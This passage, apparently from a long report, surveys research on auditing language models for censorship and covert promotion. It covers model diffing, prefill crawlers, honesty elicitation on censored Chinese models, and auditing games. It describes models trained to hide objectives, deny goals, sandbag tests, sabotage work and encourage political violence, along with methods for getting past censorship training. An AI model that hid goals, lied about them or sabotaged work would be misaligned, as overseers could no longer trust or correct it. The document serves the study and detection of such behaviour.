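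Jiralerspong and Bricken also tried to transfer each political feature to the other model, using a separately trained mapping between the two models' activations. Across 30 prompts, the Communist Party feature had almost no effect in Llama, and the American feature had none in Qwen. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers, so the result depends on one language model's ratings of political slant, though an effect this large is unlikely to come from the judge alone.

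The researchers suspected they would find political features, because earlier work had reported censorship in such models. They did not expect the copyright feature, so it is better evidence that the method can find a tendency nobody was looking for.

### What a feature leaves open

Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. In tests on artificial data with known differences, the reserved sections found more of those differences but usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false alarms because an auditor can test and discard them, but can't investigate a feature that never appears. They recommend the method as a first screen. Blind tests with planted behaviours can measure how much white-box tools help an auditor in practice.

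Results also varied between training runs. The researchers trained the same crosscoder three times from different random starting points. The broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American feature and the narrower Chinese ones each appeared in only two of the three runs. An auditor who trained one crosscoder and found no sign of promotion could have missed a feature that would appear in another run. The models compared had 8 to 20 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open-weight models, and nobody yet knows how well the method works on those.

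A feature found only in Qwen means that Qwen represents the Communist Party's views along a direction with no close counterpart in Llama, though Llama may still encode information about those views. Like a comparison of the models' answers, this method only reveals differences between them. If both models had learned the same slant, the crosscoder would probably place it in the shared part of the dictionary, where an auditor looking for differences would overlook it.

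Jiralerspong and Bricken do not say where the features came from. Qwen's could come from post-training that rewarded the party line, from state media in the pretraining text, or from both. Llama's feature for American exceptionalism may simply reflect how many American web pages it learned from, and is not evidence that Meta wanted to promote the idea.

Comparing Qwen3-8B with the version from before post-training would help separate these explanations, but the researchers' preliminary tests suggest that their method can work poorly when comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. Even a successful comparison would identify only the stage of training that produced the feature, not whether the developer intended it. OpenAI's goblins also came from post-training, though the company had not meant to promote them.

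## Questioning a model to find forbidden topics and withheld facts

Comparing two models' features can reveal a tendency nobody was looking for, but it requires both models' weights and a lot of computing. Questioning a model takes less computing. Auditors use it to find out which subjects a model avoids, without starting from a list, and to show that a model has learned something that it leaves out of its answers.

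### Searching without a list

Most tests of censorship start from subjects the tester already suspects. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) instead got models to name the subjects. A model that avoids a subject may also leave it out when asked what it avoids, so they used prefilling. In this method, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer or reasoning, and the model continues the text. If the answer already begins like a list of subjects to avoid, the model will most likely continue the list.

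Their program, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, resembles the crawlers that search engines use, which follow the links on each page to find more pages. It starts with one generic phrase, "a sensitive topic", and repeats three steps:

1. It picks a random phrase from its collection, uses prefilling to make the model list related subjects, and keeps the first ten.
2. It translates any Chinese items into English and drops those that mean nearly the same as items it already has.
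3. It has the model write six requests for help with each new item, then gives the model those requests. If the model refuses at least half the time, the item joins the collection and can start a later round.

The third step matters because a prefilled model will continue the list whether or not it refuses those subjects. Casademunt and colleagues similarly found that two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5, wrote extra examples of questions that a censored Chinese chatbot would not answer truthfully. A model can learn from news reports which subjects China censors, so naming a subject is weak evidence that the model avoids it.

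To measure how much the crawler misses, Rager and colleagues ran it on Tulu 3 8B, an open-weight model whose published safety training data covers 36 topics. They report that it found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model directly which topics it refuses revealed 28, with fewer prompts. The crawler therefore had only a small advantage on a model that describes its limits fairly openly.

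### A censored model and its "decensored" version

The advantage was clearer with DeepSeek-R1-70B, which DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's output. Direct questions did not reveal its political restrictions, but the crawler found refusals on Taiwan and Tibet, protests, human rights, COVID-19 and censorship. It found none of these in Llama 3.3, although both models refused many of the same requests about crime and violence. DeepSeek's training must therefore have introduced the political refusals.

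Almost all the refusals came after an empty reasoning section, a pattern Cyberey and Evans measured in similar models. Rager and colleagues tested whether the missing reasoning causes the refusals by forcing the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions. It refused only three, including one about types of tea. Skipping the reasoning made the model somewhat more likely to refuse, but the missing reasoning seems to be mostly a symptom of censorship.

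The AI search company Perplexity had retrained R1 to remove the censorship and released the result as R1 1776. Perplexity tested it with a fixed set of questions and found no political censorship. When the 70-billion-weight version ran in 8-bit form, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, the crawler found ten groups of topics that the model still refused, many of them sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. At full precision, the model refused none of the ten.

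A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had tested the full-precision model but was serving customers the 8-bit version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. The retraining had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding them could bring the refusals back. Auditors therefore have to test the exact version people use, because compressing a model may change the result.

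The crawler looks for refusals, so it would miss censorship in a model that answers every question with the official account. It also can't find a subject that the model never names. It needs a service that allows prefilling. When Rager and colleagues ran their tests, Anthropic's interface allowed it, but the interfaces for OpenAI's models, Gemini and Grok did not.

### Ninety questions with known answers

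After finding a subject that a model avoids, an auditor next has to show what the model knows about it. Researchers often practise on models they have trained to hide something, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). However, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) gives evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Casademunt and colleagues avoided this problem by studying released models that their developers had already censored.

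The researchers began with 960 questions that GPT-5.2 wrote on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored each answer 0 for a falsehood, 50 for a refusal or 100 for a correct answer. They kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, using ten to adjust their methods and 90 for the main test.

A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would have averaged 50, so this procedure favoured questions that it answered falsely. That suited a study of honesty, but it means the baseline results for ordinary questioning cover only roughly the worst tenth of the original questions. They are weak evidence of how often the model misleads people about China in general. Some questions were probably selected because the model happened to answer them badly a few times, and would score better if asked again. The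 fair comparison is between each method and ordinary questioning on the same 90 questions.

To establish what a good answer would include, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model without this censorship, answer each question 20 times. GPT-5.2 extracted the sensitive claims, and Gemini 3 Flash checked them, which left over 1,500 reference facts. For a question about the detention of the dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2008, the facts include his role in drafting Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms. American models both supplied and checked the facts, so any mistake they share would count against a Chinese model that answered correctly.

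### Methods of recovering the facts

Honesty elicitation refers to methods for getting truthful answers from a model that tends to give false ones. The simplest is to tell the model to be honest. Another is to put ordinary questions with truthful answers earlier in the conversation. A tester can also write the start of the model's answer, or remove the markers that divide a chat into turns and have the model continue a plain document, as it did in pretraining.

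With access to the weights, Casademunt and colleagues could also fine-tune the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, steer their activations towards truthfulness, or remove the refusal direction. They tried these methods on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. The table shows the share of reference facts that each model stated correctly across ten answers per question.

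| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary questioning | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 26.9% |
| Truthful answers earlier in the conversation | 85.9% | 49.7% |
| Continuing a plain document | 85.1% | 60.9% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Continuing the user's side of the chat | 53.6% | 18.4% |

Fine-tuning had the largest effect, raising the share of facts that the smaller model stated from about 26% to 73%. The model contradicted fewer of the facts (20%, down from 44%), so it was not just making more claims and getting some right by luck. Repetition also helped. Ten ordinary answers from Qwen3-32B together contained 69% of the facts, compared with 45% for a single answer.

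No method eliminated false answers, and several failed in ways that could mislead an auditor. Telling the smaller model to be honest recovered almost no extra information and raised its refusals from 18% to 35% of answers. Removing the refusal direction nearly ended that model's refusals, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45% to 58%. Having the model continue the user's side of the chat had worked in earlier audits of other models, but here it did worse than ordinary questioning.

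The earlier truthful answers seem to help largely by making the conversation longer, since random chat exchanges also made the models more honest. The benefit peaked at 16 examples and had declined by 32. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may have less effect in long conversations than on a single question. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning gives this idea some support. It often included a remark that the user had already asked a wide range of factual questions, followed by a decision to answer the sensitive one.

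### Did the questioning supply the facts?

The models did not learn the facts from the test itself. Ordinary questioning used the same 90 questions, so their wording can't explain the improvement. The added examples and training data did not cover censored subjects such as Charter 08. One training set, for instance, contains a model's admission that it gave dangerous advice about faulty car brakes.

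A subtler form of the objection is that some of the honesty data came from Anthropic's Claude, so training on it might have made the Qwen models imitate a Western model. Casademunt and colleagues therefore had the Qwen models write the answers in the training data. Their answers generally worked better than Claude's, and Qwen3-32B wrote the data used for the fine-tuning results in the table.

One control suggests that the source of the data still matters. Training on Alpaca, a standard set of ordinary instructions and answers, made the models more truthful, but training on the same instructions with DeepSeek's answers did not. This comparison used only the ten development questions. The researchers suspect that the original answers nudged the models towards non-Chinese values. If so, fine-tuning, like steering, is more reliable for recovering facts than opinions.

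### What a failure to recover facts means

Recovered facts show that a model was withholding knowledge, but the model may also know facts that an auditor fails to recover. An auditor who had only asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking ordinary questions, even ten times each, might have concluded that it knew roughly a quarter of the facts. Fine-tuning showed it knew at least 73%.

The remaining 27% could be missing from the weights or still suppressed. A small model has probably forgotten or never learned some details, such as the year Falun Gong's founder left China. GPT-4.1 mini stated 98% of the facts, but they came from its own answers, so this doesn't show that every model should know them.

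Results can also differ sharply between facts about the same event. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to true and false statements, without asking it to write an answer. An 8-billion-weight model strongly favoured the truth about the army's deployment against the Tiananmen protesters in 1989. It favoured a falsehood just as strongly on a more provocative item, about whether China censors discussion of the massacre. An auditor who tested only the second item could have wrongly concluded that the model had learned nothing about Tiananmen.

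### Larger models

The two best methods that leave the weights unchanged also worked on much larger models. Casademunt and colleagues again considered ten answers per question. Including truthful answers earlier in the conversation raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's share of recovered facts from 26% to 92%. Having the model continue a plain document raised the share from 41% to 92% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B. These models had evidently learned most of the facts, and their censorship was fairly easy to get around.

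GLM, MiMo and Kimi models scored well on the same questions without any special method. They may be less censored, but the researchers chose the questions because Qwen3-32B answered them badly, and another developer's model might avoid different subjects. The researchers saw some signs of censorship in Kimi, which they suggest may be milder or concern other topics.

### Can a model recognise its own false answers?

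An auditor often has no list of reference facts to check answers against. Casademunt and colleagues tested whether censored models could check their own answers instead. They showed each model its answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether the answers were accurate, unbiased and responsive. Qwen3-32B flagged 81% of its untruthful answers and 8% of its truthful ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two kinds of answer, was 86%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 92% on the same task.

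The smaller model flagged 96% of its untruthful answers, but also 29% of its truthful ones. When the researchers instead asked it whether its last answer had contained inaccuracies, it did worse than chance, reporting inaccuracies in 21% of its untruthful answers and 52% of its truthful ones. Presumably its training covered what to say about these subjects and how to defend its own replies, but not how to grade someone else's.

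This is further evidence that the models have the knowledge they withhold, though weaker evidence than a recovered fact. The question also asked about bias and evasion, so a model could have flagged an answer because it sounded like propaganda, without being able to identify the false claims. The researchers also left out the answers that are hardest to judge, those on which their measures of honesty disagreed.

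Anyone who has the weights can also use probes, which take fewer resources. Casademunt and colleagues' probes reached a balanced accuracy of 71% on Qwen3-32B and 83% on the smaller model. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more elaborate probes on about 153,000 conversations, most of them artificial, and tested them on newer Qwen and Kimi models with the same 90 questions. In all but the smallest model, the probes scored a false answer higher than a truthful one in at least 98% of comparisons. But the researchers excluded the 81% to 92% of answers that were not clearly true or clearly false, and an auditor would have to deal with half-true answers too.

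### Looking for promotion

These methods work on suppression because there is a fact to recover and check. Promotion sometimes involves such a fact too. If training has taught a model that the slower of two products is the faster one, elicitation might recover the correct figure. But a model may recommend a product too often without ever saying anything false about it, so making its answers more truthful would not necessarily reduce the recommendations.

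If the model denies favouring the product, that denial may still be a detectable falsehood. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend Bird Labs, an invented company, in answer to questions about renting computer chips, but only when the system prompt described the user as a business customer. The model recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 test questions from such customers and denied having this goal. A probe detected 94% of these false denials, with its threshold set to flag at most 2% of the model's honest answers.

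The probe did much worse on a model that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to praise itself whenever a user compared AI assistants. At the same threshold, it caught 17% of the false denials. A simpler method caught 43%. It asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and measured the probability the model assigned to admitting that it had not.

An auditor would also have to ask about the right product in the right setting. When the system prompt described the user as a free customer, the Bird Labs model gave no recommendations, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in this setting the model may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. A model might also have no internal record of a habit that its developer trained in by accident. If that was true of the preference for goblins in OpenAI's models, a probe would not have flagged a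 denial as a lie.

Counting mentions avoids that difficulty because it doesn't depend on the model describing itself accurately. A crawler could search for promotion if its third step measured how often a subject came up in unrelated conversations instead of how often the model refused to discuss it. The crawler would need a reference model for comparison, since there may be good reason for a chatbot to mention Google or the United States more often than an obscure company.

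## Tests of auditors on models with planted behaviour

Rager and colleagues could count the forbidden topics their crawler missed only because Tulu 3's developer had published the model's safety training data. Most models have no such record, so when an audit finds nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the model has no hidden tendency or the audit missed it. Researchers can measure how often audits find a hidden tendency by planting one themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a tendency into a model, and another team searches for it without knowing what it is.

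That share also depends on what the auditors are told beforehand and on what counts as finding the behaviour. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), automated auditors were told to look for an unusual preference, but not what it was for. A search by one auditor, an investigator agent, counted as a success only if its final report named the preference, such as one for owls or Fanta. An equally skilled auditor would score higher if allowed several guesses.

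### One hidden objective and four teams

Marks and colleagues ran an early game of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about 52 strange preferences of reward models, and it learned to write what a reward model would supposedly favour. For example, it put chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, recommended films and urged users to vote. These habits are forms of promotion, and they all stem from a hidden objective of pleasing the reward model. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

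Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that four teams of people investigated the model. Three teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

Questioning alone revealed little. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of samples revealed information about the preferences, and 11.4% did when they had it complete a third-person description of "the assistant". Both rates dropped to almost zero in the replication on Llama 3.3 70B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) tested the replicated model with a different set of questions and got no admissions. It also points out that reviewers can't recognise invented preferences from the answers alone. A film recommendation looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know about the documents, whereas readers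 can often recognise a government's slogans.

In the replication, the researchers also examined the model's internals with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of features for one model, much as a crosscoder does for two. One feature was active when the model recommended films, encouraged voting or followed several of the other preferences, and when the model read the documents describing them. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and technology, so its usual meaning would have been a poor clue to the preferences. The researchers did not run a new game and don't know whether the feature would have helped a team.

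Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the test. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents. A single agent found the objective only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fix on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. In one successful search, the agent inferred from internal measurements that the model might recommend bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to the model.

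The agents relied most on these internal measurements and on a tool that searched the training data by meaning. An outsider can take these measurements on an open-weight model but rarely has its training data. Anthropic warns that it developed the agents on the same game it used to test them, so the success rates may not be representative.

### Fifty-six models and a choice of tools

A single planted objective can't show which tools work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours for AuditBench, taught each one in two ways, and used two kinds of training to stop the models admitting to it. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Several behaviours are forms of promotion, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, scepticism about particular laws regulating AI, and praise of the model itself. Another is a form of suppression, in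 which the model withholds information that users might need to harm animals.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt. At the end it made ten guesses, and a search succeeded if any of them was right. These are the average success rates for some of the tools:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
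|---|---:|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a plain text, many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used methods that auditors already had. These methods didn't help when the agent had to write its own prompts. In two-thirds of the searches that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it, and when prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The successful versions had a second language model write 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran all of them, and gave the agent the results. Most of the improvement therefore came from running a method on many different prompts.

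One version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation had been taught this behaviour through documents. Using chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in only one of 16 searches. It found it in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which led it to ask about AI policy, and in 15 with generated prompts for either prefilling or plain-text continuation. The researchers had used this model while developing their tools, so the tools may do less well on an unfamiliar one.

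Generated prompts also exposed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool made the model write users' messages, it produced messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 searches of one version and 14 of 16 of another. An auditor could use the same method to look for censorship aimed at users in one country.

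Some tools made the agent worse. Steering models towards honesty often made them claim faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. The summaries of test conversations helped the agent find models that gave in to mistaken users (41 of 64 searches, up from 17), but it found the animal welfare behaviour less often (37, down from 60). The agent can also misinterpret useful evidence from a tool. One set of summaries clearly described a model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent took this for flattery.

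### Documents and demonstrations

How Sheshadri and colleagues taught a behaviour made a large difference to how often it was detected. They trained half the models on 40,000 synthetic documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. Generated plain-text prompts revealed 86.6% of the behaviours taught through documents when models had the weaker training against admitting them, and 82.6% when they had the stronger training.

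The hardest models to audit had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training. The agent's success rate on these models averaged 22.2% across all the tools. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat.

A model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour can reproduce them when prompted to continue a document. Training only on demonstrations teaches a model to act in a certain way without giving it a description to reproduce, and such a model also discloses the behaviour less readily. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the demonstrations came with an equal number of ordinary conversations, while the documents were all about the behaviour. The amount and variety of the training text may therefore explain part of the difference.

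Developers usually teach refusals and slanted answers through demonstrations and rewards, so the results for models trained on demonstrations are probably the better guide to political censorship added in post-training. The high success rates for models trained on documents may be more relevant to claims a model learned in pretraining, although AuditBench's documents, unlike ordinary propaganda, described the model's own conduct.

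Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model may not know everything else that is wrong with it. While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some generated a reply from the user after finishing their own. An error in the training data had caused this, so they corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An agent that had reported this fault would have been right but would have scored nothing for it.

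### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included models that didn't sandbag. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, so it resembles the suppression of knowledge. One team prepared five models. Two did worse than they could on certain tests, and the other three had odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives.

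The auditors spent 160 person-hours questioning the five models and examining their activations, but classified only one correctly. They judged all three normal models to be sandbagging and missed one of the two that were. After another 80 person-hours, in which they could also retrain the models, they classified two correctly. Random guessing would have classified 2.5 correctly on average.

Retraining did reveal the hidden ability. Training on a single correct example from a test restored the sandbagging models' full performance on it. But training also improved some of the models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. An auditor who fine-tunes a model to recover facts about a massacre faces a similar problem, and needs to know how much the same training improves a model that nobody suspects of censorship.

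Auditors did much better when the models did not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and added two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations using about 700 instructions. A researcher then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

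The agent's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but their averages didn't stand out because the harmless models also misbehaved at times. The researcher found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. An auditor who looked only at a model's average score across thousands of questions could similarly miss censorship of a single subject.

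### A loyalty that appears only in narrow circumstances

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, to promote a politician they do not name, in a way that would be far more dangerous than a slanted answer. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

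The behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations that matched these circumstances. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations about the same politician without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those where the extreme views favoured someone else.

The researchers then audited the models with five fixed methods, including direct questions, prefilling and having the model write the user's side. In the first round, the auditor knew only that a model might have a hidden objective. In the second, the auditor knew that it might have a secret loyalty, and in the third, the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. Each method used ten handwritten prompts, three times each, at every level of knowledge. None of the 1,350 responses from the three models revealed the loyalty.

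Some methods worked once the auditor knew the politician's name. Asking the 7-billion-weight model directly worked best, succeeding in five of 30 responses (17%). Prefilling still found nothing in any of the three models. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, also triggered the behaviour only once it knew more than the circumstances.

Even an auditor who knew both the politician and the circumstances needed a comparison. Given both facts, Petri triggered the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models, but the smallest model gave apparently loyal responses in 70% of conversations before this training. Replacing the politician's name provided a useful comparison. With the fixed methods, the 7-billion-weight model showed the behaviour in 18% of responses for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. Hirundo's test of code for different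 clients used the same approach.

Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could search for such a loyalty by testing every combination of politician and circumstance, but with 200 politicians, 50 circumstances and 20 conversations for each combination, this would take 200,000 conversations. Most political censorship is easier to find, because it appears whenever someone asks about the subject and the likely subjects are well known. The experiment is more relevant to finding covert promotion of a person or company that nobody has thought to test.

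### Screening the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they looked at the training data instead of the model. They mixed the altered conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, took 100 random conversations from each mixture, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5. These were the conversations that received the highest rating:

| Altered share of the data | Rated 5 out of 5 | Of these, altered |
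|---:|---:|---:|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The researchers argue that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation, which is true if someone reads it and recognises the problem. But probably only a minority of the altered conversations received the highest rating. A random sample from the first mixture would contain about 12 or 13 of them, and only five received that rating.

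Each sample also had two false alarms. At that rate, screening a million conversations would flag about 20,000 ordinary ones, and reviewers would have to find the altered ones among them. The counts are too small to give a reliable rate, but the difficulty is the same as in filtering out rare harmful requests.

These altered conversations encouraged political violence, which is easy to recognise, but a polite answer that leaves out the reason for a protest would probably receive a much lower rating. Screening can also fail when the data looks unrelated to the behaviour, as with the chemistry examples that taught a model to advertise NordVPN. Screening is mainly useful to developers and the auditors they allow to see the data.

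### Training part of the model

An auditor who has the weights but not the training data can test whether a model learns a suspected behaviour unusually easily. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on a few hundred examples of the behaviour but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change, usually 3% to 25%. If the model already has the tendency in some hidden circumstance, this limited training should be enough to make it appear everywhere. A model without the tendency has to learn it from scratch, so it should show it less after the same training.

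They express the result as a ratio:

R = e(*p*) / e(100%)

Here e(*p*) is the average score for how strongly the model's answers show the behaviour after training a share *p* of the trainable weights, and e(100%) is the score after training all of them. If R is close to 1, training a small share had almost the full effect. If *p* is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears.

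The researchers first tested five small Qwen models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. One failed to mention obvious dangers. Ten methods of questioning could not distinguish these models from harmless versions. After the researchers trained 5% of the weights, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the harmless versions did, although the training examples never included the system prompt that normally triggered it.

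The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Here the training examples resembled the planted behaviour without matching it. For the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples were dismissals of a company's internal safety checks and arguments for releasing powerful models quickly. The researchers had chosen these seven models partly because their planted behaviour was clear, so models with subtler behaviour might be harder to distinguish.

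Kane and colleagues also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two. Similarly, Google's Gemma 3 27B, which tends to express distress in long conversations, learned to do so from less training than two comparable models needed.

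These results suggest a way to look for a secret loyalty with fewer tests. The auditor wouldn't need to reproduce the circumstances that trigger it, so checking 200 politicians could take 200 tests instead of 10,000. In each test, the auditor would train the model on answers praising one politician. A model that learned to praise one much more easily than the others would deserve a closer look. But the list would still have to include the right politician, and nobody has tried this on models like those of Lamerton and Roger. A model might also learn to praise a famous politician faster because it has read more about that person.

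Kane and colleagues did not measure how often their method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, nor did they compare it with other methods in a realistic audit. The method also doesn't identify what triggers the behaviour, so a high R gives an auditor reason to investigate further, but the auditor can't yet show the model misbehaving in normal use.

### Traces left by narrow training

If the auditor also has the model from before the suspect training, comparing the two versions can reveal what the training was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both versions the same 10,000 random web texts and calculated the average difference between their activations:

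δ = average of (h_after − h_before)

Here h_before and h_after are the activations of the earlier and later versions at the same layer and position in the text. The researchers used the first five tokens of each text and a layer halfway through the model. The texts were unrelated to the training, yet for a model trained to love cats, the words that δ most resembled included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Adding a multiple of δ to a model's activations made it write text resembling its training data. For example, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

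The test covered 33 models, 20 of which had learned false claims from synthetic documents. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could send 50 prompts but did not see the results did so for 39%. The first agent also gave a detailed and largely correct description for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the second.

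The comparison still worked in a smaller test that used the pretrained model as the earlier version, even though δ then included the effects of all the ordinary post-training. Outsiders can sometimes make this comparison because some developers publish the pretrained model along with the finished chatbot. A company that downloads a modified copy of an open-weight model could also compare it with the original to check whether someone has added a slant.

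However, the traces faded when the researchers added unrelated text to the training data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. Minder and colleagues think that a model trained on one subject learns to represent that subject all the time, because every training example is about it. If so, a few hundred political refusals added to a large and varied post-training set should not have this effect. The method is therefore better suited to finding a late, narrow modification than censorship that was part of a model's main post-training.

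### Are planted behaviours easier or harder to find?

The success rates in these experiments would be a poor guide to real audits if planted behaviours differed greatly from the tendencies that ordinary training produces. Minder and colleagues' results are the best evidence that planted behaviours can be easier to find, at least for an auditor who examines activations. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that the behaviours they planted in their own models may be easier to find too. Auditors in most of these experiments also know that something was planted, so they have a reason to keep looking that a real auditor may not have.

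Researchers often train models with planted behaviour to defeat auditors. Taylor and colleagues note that this may make them harder to detect than models that acquired a similar tendency by accident. A model trained directly to underperform also need not write any reasoning about doing so, which removes a source of evidence. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, often included facts in its reasoning that it left out of its answer. Simple methods also recovered most of the withheld facts from several large Chinese models, which suggests that their developers had not trained them to resist such methods.

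Whether planted behaviour is a fair substitute for real censorship depends on the audit method. Having a model continue a plain document gave the best results in AuditBench and was among the best methods on the censored Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues tested. Having a model write the user's messages came second in AuditBench but did worse than ordinary questioning on the two Qwen3 models. The tests differed, since AuditBench's agent had many varied prompts and had to identify a behaviour, while the other study counted recovered facts. Still, an auditor can't assume that the ranking of methods on planted behaviours will hold for real censorship.

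When an audit misses a planted behaviour, it shows that the audit can miss behaviour of that kind, even if real cases are usually easier to find. A success is harder to interpret, because the audit may have relied on a trace or an admission that a real model would not produce.

An outside group auditing an open-weight model can test its auditors by planting several behaviours in copies of the model and giving them these copies along with some harmless ones. If the suspected behaviour is a slant in favour of one government, the planted behaviours should include slants in favour of other governments, taught through varied conversations instead of documents about the slant. The results on these copies would give readers some idea of how much to trust the auditors if they report finding nothing in the original.

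## What an audit cannot establish, and what access changes

Planting behaviours in copies of a model shows how often auditors miss the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to plant. It does not show how the original model will respond to the many questions that users ask after release but nobody asked during the audit. How much an auditor can conclude about those responses depends partly on sample size and on whether the auditor sees only the model's answers or also its weights, its training data and the company's records.

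### What can change after release

Nobody can test every prompt. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than an auditor could try. Auditors must therefore choose inputs by rules of thumb, and their choices bias the results, as Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so even an auditor who tested every prompt could only estimate how likely each answer is.

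Changes made when a model is deployed can make it more or less forthcoming. Grok 4 Fast became more forthcoming with a new system prompt, as Chinese models usually did inside coding software and a Qwen model did after fine-tuning. Compression brought back the political refusals of Perplexity's R1 1776. An audit result therefore applies to one version of the weights, run at one level of precision with a particular prompt and set of tools. A company that changes any of these has to repeat at least part of the audit.

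### How many prompts a finding needs

Suppose a model shows some tendency on a share *p* of all prompts, and an auditor draws *n* prompts at random. The probability that none of them reveals the tendency is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the auditor finds nothing, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. After 1,000 random prompts without a hit, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. Ruling out a tendency that appears on one prompt in 100,000 takes about 300,000 prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 1%.

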